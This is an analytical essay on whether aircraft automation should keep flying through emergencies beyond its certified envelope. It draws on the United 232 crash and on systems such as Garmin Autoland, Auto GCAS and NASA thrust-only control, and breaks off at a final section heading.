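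On 19 July 1989 a United Airlines DC-10 left Denver for Philadelphia by way of Chicago with 296 people aboard. At 15:16 it was cruising on autopilot when the fan disk of its tail engine broke apart. The NTSB's *United Airlines Flight 232* (1990) attributes the failure to a crack that had been growing from a flaw in the metal since early in the disk's life and that United's inspectors had missed. Fragments of the engine cut the lines of two of the aircraft's three hydraulic systems, and the break-up tore away parts of the third. Any one of the three would have been enough to fly and land. Without them the pilots could not move the control surfaces, because the DC-10 has no manual backup.

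The aircraft entered a descending right turn that the first officer could not stop. The captain took over and got no response either. He then reduced thrust on the left engine, and the wings began to level. From then on the crew steered with the two remaining engines.

This is difficult because an aircraft tends to oscillate when its elevators, the surfaces that pitch the nose up and down, stay fixed. At one speed, the trim speed, its lift balances its weight. If it flies more slowly, it sinks, gains speed, overshoots the trim speed and climbs, which slows it down again. Engineers call this oscillation a phugoid, and on a large jet each cycle takes about a minute. Pilots normally don't notice it because the elevators damp it out. The crew of United 232 had to damp it by adding and removing thrust at the right moments. They also had to keep more thrust on one side than the other to turn. Uneven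 thrust swings the nose sideways, the shape of the wings converts this into a roll, and the roll turns the aircraft. A correction could take 20 to 40 seconds to have its full effect.

An off-duty DC-10 instructor travelling in first class offered to help and reached the cockpit at about 15:29. The captain sent him back to look at the wings through the cabin windows, then gave him the throttles. He held one in each hand because the two engines needed different settings. This left the captain and first officer free for the rest of the flying. The flight engineer dumped fuel, talked to the airline's maintenance base, and went to the cabin to look at the tail. The NTSB thought the teamwork among these four showed the value of the crew training United had been giving for a decade.

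The crew had no procedure to follow because the manufacturer, the FAA and United had all considered a total hydraulic failure too unlikely to need one. The closest simulator exercise was the loss of two of the three hydraulic systems.

The controller had planned a landing on a runway about 9,000 feet long. The aircraft was hard to turn left and came out lined up with a shorter, closed runway, and the captain decided to continue. In the last 20 seconds it was flying at about 215 knots and sinking at 1,620 feet per minute. At that rate, a correction that needed 20 to 40 seconds had to begin between 540 and 1,080 feet above the ground. The nose and the right wing dropped at about 100 feet. The right wingtip struck first, and the aircraft rolled over and caught fire. The crash killed 112 people, including a passenger who died a month later, and 184 survived.

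Investigators later had DC-10 captains, instructors and test pilots fly the damaged aircraft in a simulator. They could generally control the speed, touchdown point, direction or rate of descent separately, but hardly ever all at once. The NTSB concluded that nobody could have landed the aircraft successfully on a runway and that training would not have helped. It wrote that the crew's performance "greatly exceeded reasonable expectations".

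United 232 is a good argument for reading "never give up" as a demand for the best attempt, not for guaranteed success. The emergency was far outside anything the crew's training or the aircraft's certification covered, and 184 people survived because the crew kept trying. A computer might have done better at the throttles, since damping a phugoid is largely a matter of timing. Alves and colleagues suggest an adaptive controller, which would keep estimating how the damaged aircraft responds and adjust its commands to match. *Development and Flight Test of an Augmented Thrust-Only Flight Control System* (Burcham, Maine and colleagues, 1996) reports that a thrust-only system can land an airliner safely. But the accident is also a warning about small crews, because the work took four people and a lone pilot with an AI copilot would have had to do all of it.

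### The argument and the objections to it

The case for never giving up has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody or something must be flying the aircraft at all times.
2. On a reduced-crew flight, the only pilot may be unavailable.
3. This can happen when the aircraft is outside the automation's certified envelope.
4. So the automation must sometimes fly where nobody has certified it to.

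Even when the right choice is to leave the controls alone, something has to watch the aircraft and decide when to stop waiting, and this is part of flying it. Waiting is reasonable for a short time when automation doesn't understand the situation and the aircraft is undamaged. Air France 447 would have roughly held its altitude for a while if the pilot had not touched the controls. United 232, however, went into a descending turn as soon as it lost its hydraulics, and it continuously tended to turn right afterwards.

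If airlines kept two pilots, automation would not have to cover for the absence of a lone pilot. In a paper for the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the pilots' federation IFALPA accepts that automation can make a two-pilot crew safer, but argues that it cannot compensate for having only one pilot left "without compromising safety". This does not refute Alves and colleagues, who ask what a system would have to do if it replaced a pilot. One may agree with their answer and take it as a reason not to replace the pilot. A second pilot does not remove the problem entirely, however. A sudden loss of cabin pressure or a cockpit full of smoke affects both pilots, and on Air France 447 neither of the two copilots present recognised the stall.

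A pilot on the ground could also cover for an absent one. EASA lists ground assistance among the measures that might compensate for a smaller crew. A pilot on the ground isn't exposed to smoke in the cockpit and can call on colleagues. But United 232 shows how little advice from the ground may achieve. The crew described their problem to the maintenance base at 15:27, but the specialists there could tell them nothing new. At 15:45 the airline's engineers were still assembling. At 15:54, six minutes before the crash, a dispatcher passed on a question about diverting to Lincoln, Nebraska, for a longer runway, and received no reply. The air traffic controller, who had the narrower job of guiding the crew to an airport, was much more useful.

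A ground pilot with remote controls could do more than advise, but the commands would have to reach the aircraft over a data link, and automation on board would have to carry them out. That automation would also have to fly the aircraft while the ground pilot worked out what was happening, and whenever the link failed. A ground pilot might therefore shorten the time the automation flew alone, but the automation could not disconnect during that time.

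One reply to the third premise is that engineers should widen the envelope, either by certifying the automation for more kinds of failure or by changing the aircraft so that those failures do less harm. After the Sioux City accident, the DC-10's manufacturer designed a valve that closes when one hydraulic system starts losing fluid, and the FAA made it compulsory. With this valve, a crew whose aircraft suffered the same damage would keep some control of pitch and roll. The valve is a much better remedy than skilful flying with the throttles because it is simple and testable.

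There was evidence for such a change before 1989. The NTSB lists an L-1011 that lost three of its four hydraulic systems in 1981, when parts escaped from its tail engine, and landed safely using the fourth. In 1985, a Boeing 747 in Japan lost all four when a badly repaired bulkhead gave way. Its crew also tried to steer with the engines, but more than 500 people died. A failure described as "beyond what is certifiable" can therefore be one that engineers could have dealt with but had not.

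A wider envelope still has limits, and for learned systems nobody may know exactly where they are. Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, point out that detecting when a system has left its operating domain relies on a complete definition of that domain, which they doubt is possible for functions such as interpreting camera images. They also note that it is hard to build a monitor for surprises, because these are by definition cases nobody knew about.

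So the three premises hold, at least for a reduced crew. The conclusion does not quite follow from them, because an attempt to fly can be worse than no attempt. It follows only if the automation will probably do better than the alternatives, such as leaving the controls alone or waking a pilot and handing over at once, and that depends on the failure.

### Losing airspeed, power or true data

Loss of airspeed data is the case in which this assumption is easiest to defend. The automation has lost one measurement, but the controls work and other sensors still show the aircraft's attitude. Pilots are told to hold a constant pitch and thrust, and Alves and colleagues think an automated system could do the same. They add that it might do slightly better by combining old air data with live groundspeed. One simple method is to work out the tailwind just before the probes fail, by subtracting the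 airspeed from the groundspeed, and to assume that it stays the same:

$$v_{\text{air}} \approx v_{\text{ground}} - w_0$$

Here *v*<sub>air</sub> is the estimated airspeed, *v*<sub>ground</sub> the current groundspeed and *w*<sub>0</sub> the last known tailwind. The size of the error equals the change in tailwind since *w*<sub>0</sub> was measured. Suppose the aircraft was flying at 470 knots through the air and 490 over the ground, so the tailwind was 20 knots. If the groundspeed then falls to 480, the system estimates an airspeed of 460. If the tailwind has dropped to zero, the true airspeed is 480.

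An error like that matters at high altitude, where the stall speed is close to the speed at which high-speed buffeting starts. The estimate also gets worse with time, especially near storms. On Air France 447, however, one of the airspeed displays was correct again after about half a minute. Automation that stayed on and held pitch and thrust for that long would have satisfied both the accepted-handover and best-attempt readings, and given the pilots time to find out what was wrong.

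An AI copilot stops working if the aircraft loses all electrical power, so it cannot satisfy either reading of "never give up", whatever its designers intended about handovers. Airliners have several generators and batteries to prevent this, and many can also lower a small turbine into the airflow to drive an emergency generator.

They can prepare for the stage before that, when the aircraft is on emergency power and can run only some of its equipment. The large computers that an AI copilot might need would be obvious candidates to switch off. Fenn and colleagues discuss "limp home" backups, which do less than the main system but are easier to trust. For an AI copilot, this could be a small computer that keeps the wings level and holds a heading. It should also start the handover early, by waking or calling the pilot and showing how many minutes of power remain. If it gave no warning until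 the battery ran out, it would repeat the behaviour of today's autopilots.

In both of these cases the automation can detect that something is wrong, but it may not be able to if its data are false and look sound. Rutten and colleagues consider failures hardest to detect when they trigger no alert and the wrong values stay within a plausible range. Their example is GPS spoofing, in which false satellite signals make the aircraft appear to be somewhere else. Fenn and colleagues likewise expect it to be easier to detect that an AI function has stopped than that it is giving wrong outputs.

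An AI copilot given false data would behave as though it were inside its certified envelope. It would keep steering the aircraft by that data, without entering a special mode or asking for help. The nose-down software on the Boeing 737 MAX persisted in this way. Automation that disconnects is safer when a pilot is ready to take over.

Designers of self-driving cars have proposed a partial remedy, which Fenn and colleagues examine. When a measurement is too uncertain, the system replaces it with a pessimistic value. For example, a car that can't reliably measure how slippery the road is could treat it as very slippery and slow down. This works only if a safe pessimistic value exists and the system's estimate of its own uncertainty is trustworthy. Airspeed at high altitude has no such value. A system that treats the airspeed as too low will speed up and may overspeed, while one that treats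 it as too high will slow down and may stall.

Persistence helps, then, as long as the automation can check its information against an independent source and still has a control that works roughly as expected. The United 232 captain made one change, to the left engine's thrust, and saw the wings start to level. An automated system could likewise make small, reversible changes and check the aircraft's response after each one. If the response keeps differing from its predictions, its model of the aircraft is probably wrong. It should then make smaller inputs, report the mismatch to the pilot, and offer the pilot control.

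### Certifying flight outside the envelope

Alves and colleagues want regulators to adjust certification requirements for never-give-up situations, and say that lowering them seems uncontroversial. A regulator that insisted on proof of safety would rule out any automated attempt to save an aircraft like United 232, because nobody could provide that proof. Regulators already accept something similar with human pilots, whom they examine on a limited set of emergencies, relying on general skill for the rest.

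But designers could use a lower standard as an excuse for weak work, which Rushby calls a "getout", and the automation could enter the mode unnecessarily, which he calls a "trap".

The excuse is tempting because the boundary of the mode depends on what the designers have certified. If they do less work on ordinary failures, more of those failures fall outside the envelope and qualify for the lower standard. Airspeed loss, for example, has happened too often for a manufacturer to call it unforeseeable. Alves and colleagues say that difficult cases must still get strong certification when they require it, but do not say how to identify those cases.

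Regulators could require an aircraft to meet all the normal safety targets with the never-give-up mode switched off. Designers could then add the mode as a last resort, but could not count it toward those targets. This would work well in today's two-pilot cockpits. It is awkward for a reduced crew, because the automation's ability to keep flying is part of the justification for removing a pilot and therefore has to count. Manufacturers would then need full certification for whatever replaces the second pilot in foreseeable emergencies, including keeping control of the aircraft until a pilot accepts the handover. Only the automation's attempts beyond that could meet a lower standard.

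In the designs that Fenn and colleagues review, a complex learned function does the normal work, and a simpler, much more thoroughly checked backup takes over if a monitor finds a fault. An adaptive controller for a crippled aircraft would be complex and hard to check, yet it would act in the worst conditions, so this mode should come last, after the well-tested backups have failed or turned out not to apply.

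Aviation has one modest precedent. Alves and colleagues mention that certification guidelines let electronic engine controls operate for a limited time with known faults. This allowance is based on years of service experience, and each control affects only one engine. A never-give-up mode would control the whole aircraft and would be used so rarely that little service experience could accumulate.

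The risk of a mistaken entry is easier to see with some arithmetic. Let *e* be how often per flight hour the mode is truly needed, and *b* how much it then reduces the chance of a fatal crash. Let *f* be how often per flight hour the automation enters it by mistake, and *h* the chance that a mistaken entry causes a fatal crash. The mode makes flying safer only if

$$e \times b > f \times h$$

Suppose an aircraft needs the mode once in ten million flight hours, and the mode then cuts the chance of a fatal crash by half. Suppose one in a hundred mistaken entries into the mode is fatal. Mistaken entries must then be rarer than one in 200,000 flight hours, or the mode will kill more people than it saves. These figures are illustrative, but the need will always be rare, so even an occasional mistake can cancel the benefit.

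Alves and colleagues report that earlier research programmes also worried about this, and they expect the safe-flight monitor to prevent it. But they also write that if the monitor's alarm persists, the flight enters either a never-give-up situation or one that the crew must resolve together. A persistent false alarm could therefore start the never-give-up mode that the monitor is supposed to guard.

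The harm from entering the mode by mistake also depends on what the mode does first. Holding pitch and thrust for half a minute would do little damage to a healthy aircraft, but steering with the engines while ignoring working controls could do a great deal. Designers could let the automation start the mild actions readily and require much stronger evidence before the drastic ones.

### A declared emergency

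Alves and colleagues propose that air traffic control treat an aircraft in this mode as if a pilot had declared an emergency. The system's goal would also change from completing the planned flight to landing as soon as possible. This is sensible, and some of it is easy to arrange. Controllers can keep other aircraft away and alert the fire services, provided the automation can send them information about the situation.

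Landing "as soon as possible" still requires decisions. Sioux City's airport did not normally receive DC-10s, and its fire cover was in a category for smaller airliners, with less than half the extinguishing agent of the category recommended for a DC-10. The airline wanted the longer runway at Lincoln, but the crew stayed with Sioux City because they thought the aircraft might be structurally unsound and controllers were already directing them there. An AI copilot would have to weigh the same things, including how long the damaged aircraft was likely to hold together, which no sensor measures directly.

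Landing is sometimes the wrong goal. If the probes ice over in the middle of the Atlantic and will probably clear in a minute, the system should hold the aircraft steady and wait. It therefore needs a way to leave this mode. Once the data have been valid again for some time, the automation could return to normal flight and let the pilot or the airline decide whether to continue.

### Hopeless cases

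At 15:51 the controller asked United 232 to widen its turn, partly to keep it away from Sioux City. The captain answered, "whatever you do, keep us away from the city." He put the safety of people on the ground ahead of any advantage a more direct path might have given those on board. If an AI copilot were flying alone, somebody would have had to make this choice in advance.

Rushby suggests that automation may need "a notion of ethics for the worst case", and compares this with trolley problems, in which someone dies whatever you choose. Alves and colleagues are pessimistic about building one. They say hand-written rules could not cover all the variables, and machine learning would not work either, because too many people would have to die before a system learned which actions to avoid. Even if it could learn, they think it would learn only what people do, whereas ethics has to be taught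 from outside. They also ask how anyone could be sure that the result worked.

The objection to machine learning is weak, since a system can learn from simulated crashes. But simulation can't determine how to score each outcome. Somebody has to decide how to weigh a death on the ground against a death on board, and a small chance of saving everyone against a better chance of saving half. Regulators and the public could debate these questions before any flight, while the captain of United 232 had no time to do so. A simple rule, such as avoiding built-up areas when control is doubtful, might cover many of the likely cases.

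Calling a case hopeless is itself risky. About fifteen minutes after the engine failed, the United 232 captain told the crew, "we're not gonna make the runway fellas". Shortly afterwards he thought they would have to ditch, but a few minutes later he decided to try for Sioux City, and they reached the runway. Automation that had settled on a forced landing in open country when the captain was least hopeful, and stopped looking for alternatives, might have missed a better chance. Whatever ethical rules the system follows, it should keep recalculating what the aircraft can still reach.

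### What a real system could do

Engineers could build a system that keeps control until the pilot accepts a handover, and could test it against every fault that leaves the computers running and the aircraft controllable. The guarantee would not be absolute, but manufacturers could state how often it was likely to fail, as they do for other critical functions.

Continuous responsibility is harder to achieve because it depends partly on the pilot. A system can record that a pilot accepted the task, but the pilot may not understand what the aircraft is doing, as on Air France 447. To meet the rule's purpose as well as its wording, the system would need to recognise when a pilot has accepted control but cannot exercise it. Rutten's team found no single instrument that can always do this.

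Regulators would have to require something more specific than a "best attempt", because a manufacturer could claim that for any system that stays switched on. They could require evidence that the system's attempts usually work better than leaving the aircraft alone, based on a wide range of simulated failures that the designers had not seen in advance. No system can guarantee success, because the aircraft may be too badly damaged for anyone to land.

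Automation that never yields would be fairly easy to build, but the best reason not to build it is that its data may be false. A pilot who looks out the window and sees a mountain where the map shows a valley may be the only crew member with the right information.

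## Systems in use or flown that stay engaged or take control

Some aircraft already carry automation that stays on through a serious fault, or takes over when the pilot does nothing. Each system handles one kind of emergency, and their makers did not design them to be crew members. Still, their records are the best available evidence of how "never give up" works in practice.

### Garmin Autoland

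In October 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and later crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people aboard. Its pilots had not answered controllers for nearly four hours. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that this accident inspired Emergency Autoland, which the avionics maker Garmin designed to land light aircraft and small business jets when the pilot can't.

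A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It also starts automatically if the pilot has not interacted with the aircraft for some time, or after a loss of cabin pressure. In that case a related function, Emergency Descent Mode, first takes the aircraft down towards thicker air, and Autoland follows if that mode stays on. Autoland then works through these steps:

1. It engages the autopilot and autothrottle and holds the wings level, or climbs if there is high ground nearby.
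2. It chooses an airport by comparing factors such as runway size, wind and rain, and plans a route that avoids terrain and bad weather.
3. It announces the emergency on the radio, on both the international emergency frequency and the airport's own.
4. Near the airport it lowers the flaps and landing gear, then lands.
5. It brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines.

A pilot can cancel Autoland at any time. Garmin expected that passengers would usually be the ones watching it, so it lets them talk to air traffic controllers through a touchscreen, which keeps their hands away from the flight controls and the autopilot disconnect button.

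Autoland makes only one attempt at a landing because Garmin did not program it to go around (break off an approach and try again). According to The Air Current, the King Air's flight manual supplement doesn't mention this. A pilot supervising a bad approach might therefore wait for a go-around that Autoland won't perform.

Garmin received its first certification for Autoland in May 2020. Walsh (2026), in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*, reports that more than 15 aircraft models now offer the system, including two twin-engine jets certified in 2026. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, reports that as of October 2026 the system had landed an aircraft in a real emergency only once.

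### The first real emergency

On 20 December 2025 a Beechcraft King Air B200 carrying two pilots and no passengers suddenly lost cabin pressure while climbing through 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Its operator, Buffalo River Aviation, says that the pilots immediately put on oxygen masks and that Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed it safely.

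On the way, a synthetic voice told the control tower "pilot incapacitation" and "emergency autoland in 19 minutes", according to a recording of the frequency cited in Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*. But neither pilot was incapacitated. The operator says this and has an interest in doing so, but other evidence agrees. A pilot in another aircraft heard one of the crew report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency, apparently through an oxygen mask. The pilots' association AOPA describes a fire-service video of two people who had left the King Air on their own, and nobody received medical treatment.

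The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio. He cleared it to land on any runway and told another pilot that the airport was closed. Some early news coverage repeated the automated message as fact. AVweb later updated its article *Garmin Autoland Safely Lands King Air After Pilot Incapacitation* to explain that the crew had chosen to let the system land.

A call to the tower would have cleared this up, but a pilot flying nearby recorded one of the crew saying that they could only use the emergency frequency. Someone else on the radio explained that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequencies. The crew decided to keep Autoland on, and the operator cites as reasons the cloud, mountains, icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss, and the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of Garmin's emergency systems. It says the pilots monitored the landing and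 were ready to take over.

In its first real use, Autoland left controllers misinformed about the pilots' condition. The system inferred their condition from the event that had triggered Autoland, and the pilots could not correct the inference while it was flying. A button that let the crew report they were conscious and gave them back the radio would solve most of this. Garmin told The Air Current that it had spent less time considering what a conscious pilot would want and that it was learning from the event. The FAA said it was investigating.

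### A lower standard, and a wider use

For decades, airliners with two or three copies of critical equipment have landed themselves in fog at suitably equipped airports. Garmin thought the same requirements would make Autoland too expensive for small aircraft. It argued that an emergency system could be held to a lower standard of reliability, because passengers whose pilot has collapsed will probably die without it. American and European regulators broadly agreed. Neither Garmin nor the FAA has said which requirements were relaxed.

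This is a real example of the lower standard that Alves and colleagues want for never-give-up situations, and the Colorado flight shows a weakness in it. To use invented figures, suppose Autoland crashes in one landing out of a thousand. That is an enormous improvement for passengers whose pilot is unconscious, but if a healthy crew would crash in only one such emergency out of ten thousand, leaving Autoland on makes a crash ten times more likely. The King Air's crew had good reasons to think their own risk was higher than usual, but the case for certifying the system did not cover their choice to leave it on.

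The King Air's manual limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation. The operator relied instead on the pilot in command's authority to break any rule as far as an emergency requires. Rushby's worry that automation could enter an emergency mode unnecessarily also applies. On this occasion the trigger worked as designed and did no harm, but the incapacitation it was supposed to indicate had not occurred.

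Reliable Robotics intends its "continuous engagement autopilot" for the Cessna Caravan, a small utility aircraft, to operate in every phase of a normal flight, from taxi to landing, with a pilot supervising. It therefore has to meet the normal safety requirements for small aircraft as well as the existing standards for automatic landing. An AI copilot that flew routinely would need to meet the same requirements.

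### Auto GCAS

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. They can also become disoriented or distracted and fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Lockheed Martin developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, with the US Air Force and NASA, and it entered service on F-16s in 2014.

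Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, gives its three design rules in order of priority:

1. **Do no harm.** The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put either in danger.
2. **Do not interfere.** It must let the pilot fly low, fight and keep close formation, and act only when it has to.
3. **Prevent collisions.** It must manoeuvre automatically to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

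Preventing collisions comes last in the system's order of priorities, and that order determines what the system does when its data are uncertain. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains that if such a system cannot verify the aircraft's attitude, it does nothing, because a pull-up based on a false attitude could fly the aircraft into the ground.

The computer repeatedly predicts the path of the escape manoeuvre it would fly and compares it with a stored terrain map. If the escape would only just clear the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is on a safe path. The pilot can override the system or switch it off beforehand. Two arrowheads on the pilot's display move towards each other as the takeover approaches.

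In one case Shapiro describes, a student pilot fainted in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor repeatedly radioed him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up less than four seconds before it would have hit the ground.

Auto GCAS does not find an airport or compensate for damage. It also returns control without waiting for the pilot to accept it, so nobody is flying the aircraft if the pilot is still unconscious.

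### Avoiding false activations

Earlier systems only warned the pilot, which could not help a pilot who was unconscious, and they gave conscious pilots too many unnecessary warnings. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, identified excessive nuisance warnings as the technology's main limitation. Taking control unnecessarily is worse than giving an unnecessary warning, and pilots would probably switch off a system that did it.

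To find out when a pull-up stops being a nuisance, the developers had pilots fly towards terrain and recover at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that this gave the designers a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots would no longer object to a recovery and when the best possible recovery would just clear the ground.

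A test pilot quoted by Aviation Today (2018) puts the threshold at 1.5 seconds. Errors in the aircraft's position, the terrain map and the autopilot's flying must all fit within the available time, or the system will act too early or too late.

Designers had previously used height above the ground, which works badly because it doesn't reflect how fast the aircraft is approaching the ground. At 500 knots, an aircraft in a vertical dive loses about 1,270 feet in 1.5 seconds, but one descending at ten degrees loses only about 220. A fixed height that was safe for the dive would cause constant false activations in the shallower descent.

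The test team simulated every run before flying it. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project* (Skoog, 2009) describes first runs that left at least four seconds of reaction time. Later runs cut this to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, and the crew could stop the sequence when they were no longer comfortable. Shapiro reports that by autumn 2010 the programme had logged 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure.

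Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots, whose trust in the system depended mainly on whether it avoided false alarms. The developers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash seen in the past, but Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots may trust the system too much and fly more aggressively if they believe it will always save them.

The same method would be harder to apply to an airliner. A fighter has enough thrust to escape by climbing straight ahead, but a slower aircraft may also need to turn left or right, so its computer has to compare at least three escape paths. In 2018 Airbus and Boeing told Aviation Today that they had no near-term plans for such a system.

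### How many pilots it has saved

Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reports that the head of Lockheed's Israeli division gave the same figures as a minimum when announcing a contract to equip Israel's F-16s with the system. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* puts the totals at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

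The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) counts 15 people saved, which seems to include F-22 pilots as well. Auto GCAS activated in three F-22 incidents between 2016 and 2021. The Air Force Safety Center regards all three as saves, and adding them to the laboratory's 12 gives 15. Lockheed counted only one of the three. Such counts can differ because calling an incident a save means judging that the pilot would not have recovered in time.

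The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s have had no crashes of this kind since the Air Force installed the system. But according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Investigation*, a pilot in the Thunderbirds display team fainted in April 2018 and died when his F-16CM hit the Nevada desert. His death counts against the claim only if his aircraft had a working Auto GCAS that was switched on.

Even the lowest count is good evidence that the system saves lives. But the counts don't include unwanted pull-ups in service, so they cannot show the full balance of benefit and harm. Air forces evidently think the benefit is greater. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS* reports that two of the Navy's carrier jets, the Super Hornet and the Growler, will get the system. Taiwan lost an F-16V at sea in January 2026 while waiting for it, then asked the US Air Force to speed up the work, according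 to 自由時報's *F-16「自動防撞地系統」測試中 我曾call美空軍上將要求「加速」* (2026). Taiwan and the United States have been testing the new software since July.

### Airliner autopilots that stay engaged

Manufacturers have removed some of the reasons the autopilot would disconnect on recent airliners. The Boeing 787 and Airbus A350, for example, can estimate airspeed without pitot probes, which iced over on Air France 447.

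The estimate starts from the fact that in steady flight the wings must produce enough lift to carry the aircraft's weight. Lift depends on the speed and the angle of attack. If the computer knows the weight and the angle, it can work out the speed:

$$v \approx \sqrt{\frac{2\,n\,W}{\rho_0\,S\,C_L(\alpha)}}$$

*W* is the aircraft's weight, and *n* is the load factor, which is 1 in level flight and higher in a turn. *S* is the wing area, and *C*<sub>L</sub>(α) is the lift coefficient, which engineers have measured for each angle of attack α. Because ρ<sub>0</sub> is the standard density of air at sea level, *v* is close to the speed a cockpit instrument shows, not the true speed through thin air. At high speed the lift coefficient also depends on how close the aircraft is to the speed of sound, so the real calculation is more complicated.

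The method's estimate of speed depends on the square root of the weight, so a 2 per cent error in weight produces only about a 1 per cent error in speed. Unlike an estimate from groundspeed, it doesn't depend on the wind. But it does need an accurate angle-of-attack reading, and the sensors that supply it can also freeze or fail, as one did on the 737 MAX.

A substitute speed appears on the pilots' displays. Depending on the aircraft type and how many readings are lost, it can also let the autopilot keep working, and the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot in the usual way. There is little public data on how these functions have performed in service, so the case for them rests mainly on their design.

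The 787's autopilot can also stay engaged after both engines fail. Mike Carriker, then a chief pilot at Boeing, explained the design in *Top-Level Automation* (Rosenkrans, 2012). A small turbine in the airflow supplies emergency power, and the engines automatically try to restart. The pilots select a heading and a mode that holds speed, then "sit there". With no thrust, the aircraft has to descend to keep its speed, so the autopilot gives the pilots time but does not choose a landing place. Near the ground, there may be too little time for a restart. Carriker did not cite an emergency in which the design had worked.

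Airbus has taken a similar approach to hydraulic failure. Terry Lutz, an Airbus test pilot, told the same conference that crews can switch off all eight of the A380's engine-driven hydraulic pumps and still fly on autopilot. Some control surfaces have electrically powered actuators with their own hydraulic fluid. Lutz expected future autopilots to work in more degraded conditions, but he was doubtful about a "big red button" that could recover an aircraft from anything, because it would be very difficult to test in every unusual case.

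### Landing with the engines alone

After United 232, NASA engineers developed a computer system to do what the crew had done by hand. The pilot used dials to set the descent angle and direction, and the computer moved the throttles. It damped the phugoid oscillation by measuring the aircraft's motion and correcting it continuously.

NASA landed an F-15 fighter in this way in April 1993 and an MD-11, the DC-10's successor, in August 1995. Burcham and colleagues, who reported on the MD-11 flights, installed the system by changing software in existing computers. The normal controls still worked during these test landings, so the pilots could take over if something went wrong, which a crew that had really lost its controls could not do.

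The system needs power, working computers and controllable thrust on both sides of the aircraft. Engines also respond slowly, which leaves little margin for a gust close to the ground.

NASA later studied simpler versions, but airlines never adopted the method, and crews have still had to improvise it. In November 2003 a missile hit a DHL cargo Airbus A300 leaving Baghdad, and all its hydraulic systems failed. The three-person crew steered with the throttles and landed safely. Manufacturers have mostly tried to prevent the emergency instead, with safeguards like the DC-10's shut-off valve and the A380's electric actuators. That is reasonable, but software already on the aircraft would have been a cheap extra defence.

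### How the systems compare

| System | What starts it | How the pilot takes control back | Where it stops working | Record | Reading of "never give up" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garmin Autoland | A button, no pilot activity, or lost cabin pressure | Cancels it | Cannot go around | One emergency landing; over 2,500 aircraft equipped | Accepted handover once it is on; continuous responsibility after a delay |
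| Auto GCAS | A predicted crash into the ground | Overrides it, or waits a few seconds | Doubtful data; damaged aircraft | 13 pilots and 12 F-16s saved, by Lockheed's count | None in full; continuous responsibility for a few seconds |
| Substitute airspeed | Lost or conflicting airspeed readings | Disconnects the autopilot | Wrong angle of attack or weight | Little public data | Accepted handover for this fault, if the autopilot stays on |
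| 787 autopilot without engines | Both engines stop | Disconnects the autopilot | Too little height; no choice of landing place | A design described by Boeing's pilot | Accepted handover for this fault |
| NASA's thrust-only control | The pilot selects it | Uses the normal controls, if they work | No usable thrust on one side | Test landings in 1993 and 1995; never in airline service | Best attempt, with a pilot directing it |

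None of these systems guarantees success, and a pilot can override all of them. Thrust-only control is the only one that comes close to a best attempt after a failure the aircraft's designers had considered too unlikely to plan for, and it never entered service. The others work because engineers anticipated a particular emergency and widened the certified envelope to include it. Flying on beyond anything certified, which Alves and colleagues consider the hardest part of the demand, has almost no service record.

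Auto GCAS also deliberately departs from "never give up". When its data are doubtful, it does nothing and leaves the pilot in control. That makes sense in a fighter, where the pilot is usually conscious and a wrong pull-up could kill. An AI copilot flying alone could not use the same rule, because nobody else could fly the aircraft.

### Conventional and learned software

The Air Current describes Autoland as deterministic, meaning it behaves repeatably within its certified limits. This is more accurate than the label "AI-powered" used in OECD's *First Real-World Use of AI Autoland System Safely Lands Plane After Emergency* (2025), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. Garmin says it needed an explainable method for choosing an airport. Auto GCAS likewise follows explicit rules about trajectories and terrain.

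This affects how far the test results can be generalized. If 1,670 pull-ups produce no failures, and the tests are independent and typical of real use, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/1,670, or one in 560. That is useful but far from the reliability that regulators demand of an airliner. The engineers could support it by running simulations and inspecting the rules to check that the system would work the same way in cases between the tested ones. For a learned system, 1,670 successes would give the same statistical bound, but the engineers would have no readable rules to help them extend it to new conditions.

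Autoland's single success is even weaker evidence, because a system that worked only half the time would have had a 50% chance of the same result. Autoland's certification tests are much stronger evidence, but they apply to Garmin's software, not to a neural network that does the same job.

The findings about people apply better to learned systems. Pilots object to false activations whatever software causes them, and a conscious crew would also want their radio back from a learned system. Auto GCAS also works regardless of why an aircraft is heading for the ground. With suitable escape manoeuvres, a similar system could protect an aircraft from a learned copilot's mistakes as well as a pilot's, as long as it and the copilot did not rely on the same faulty data.

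## Who has the final say, and who answers for the result

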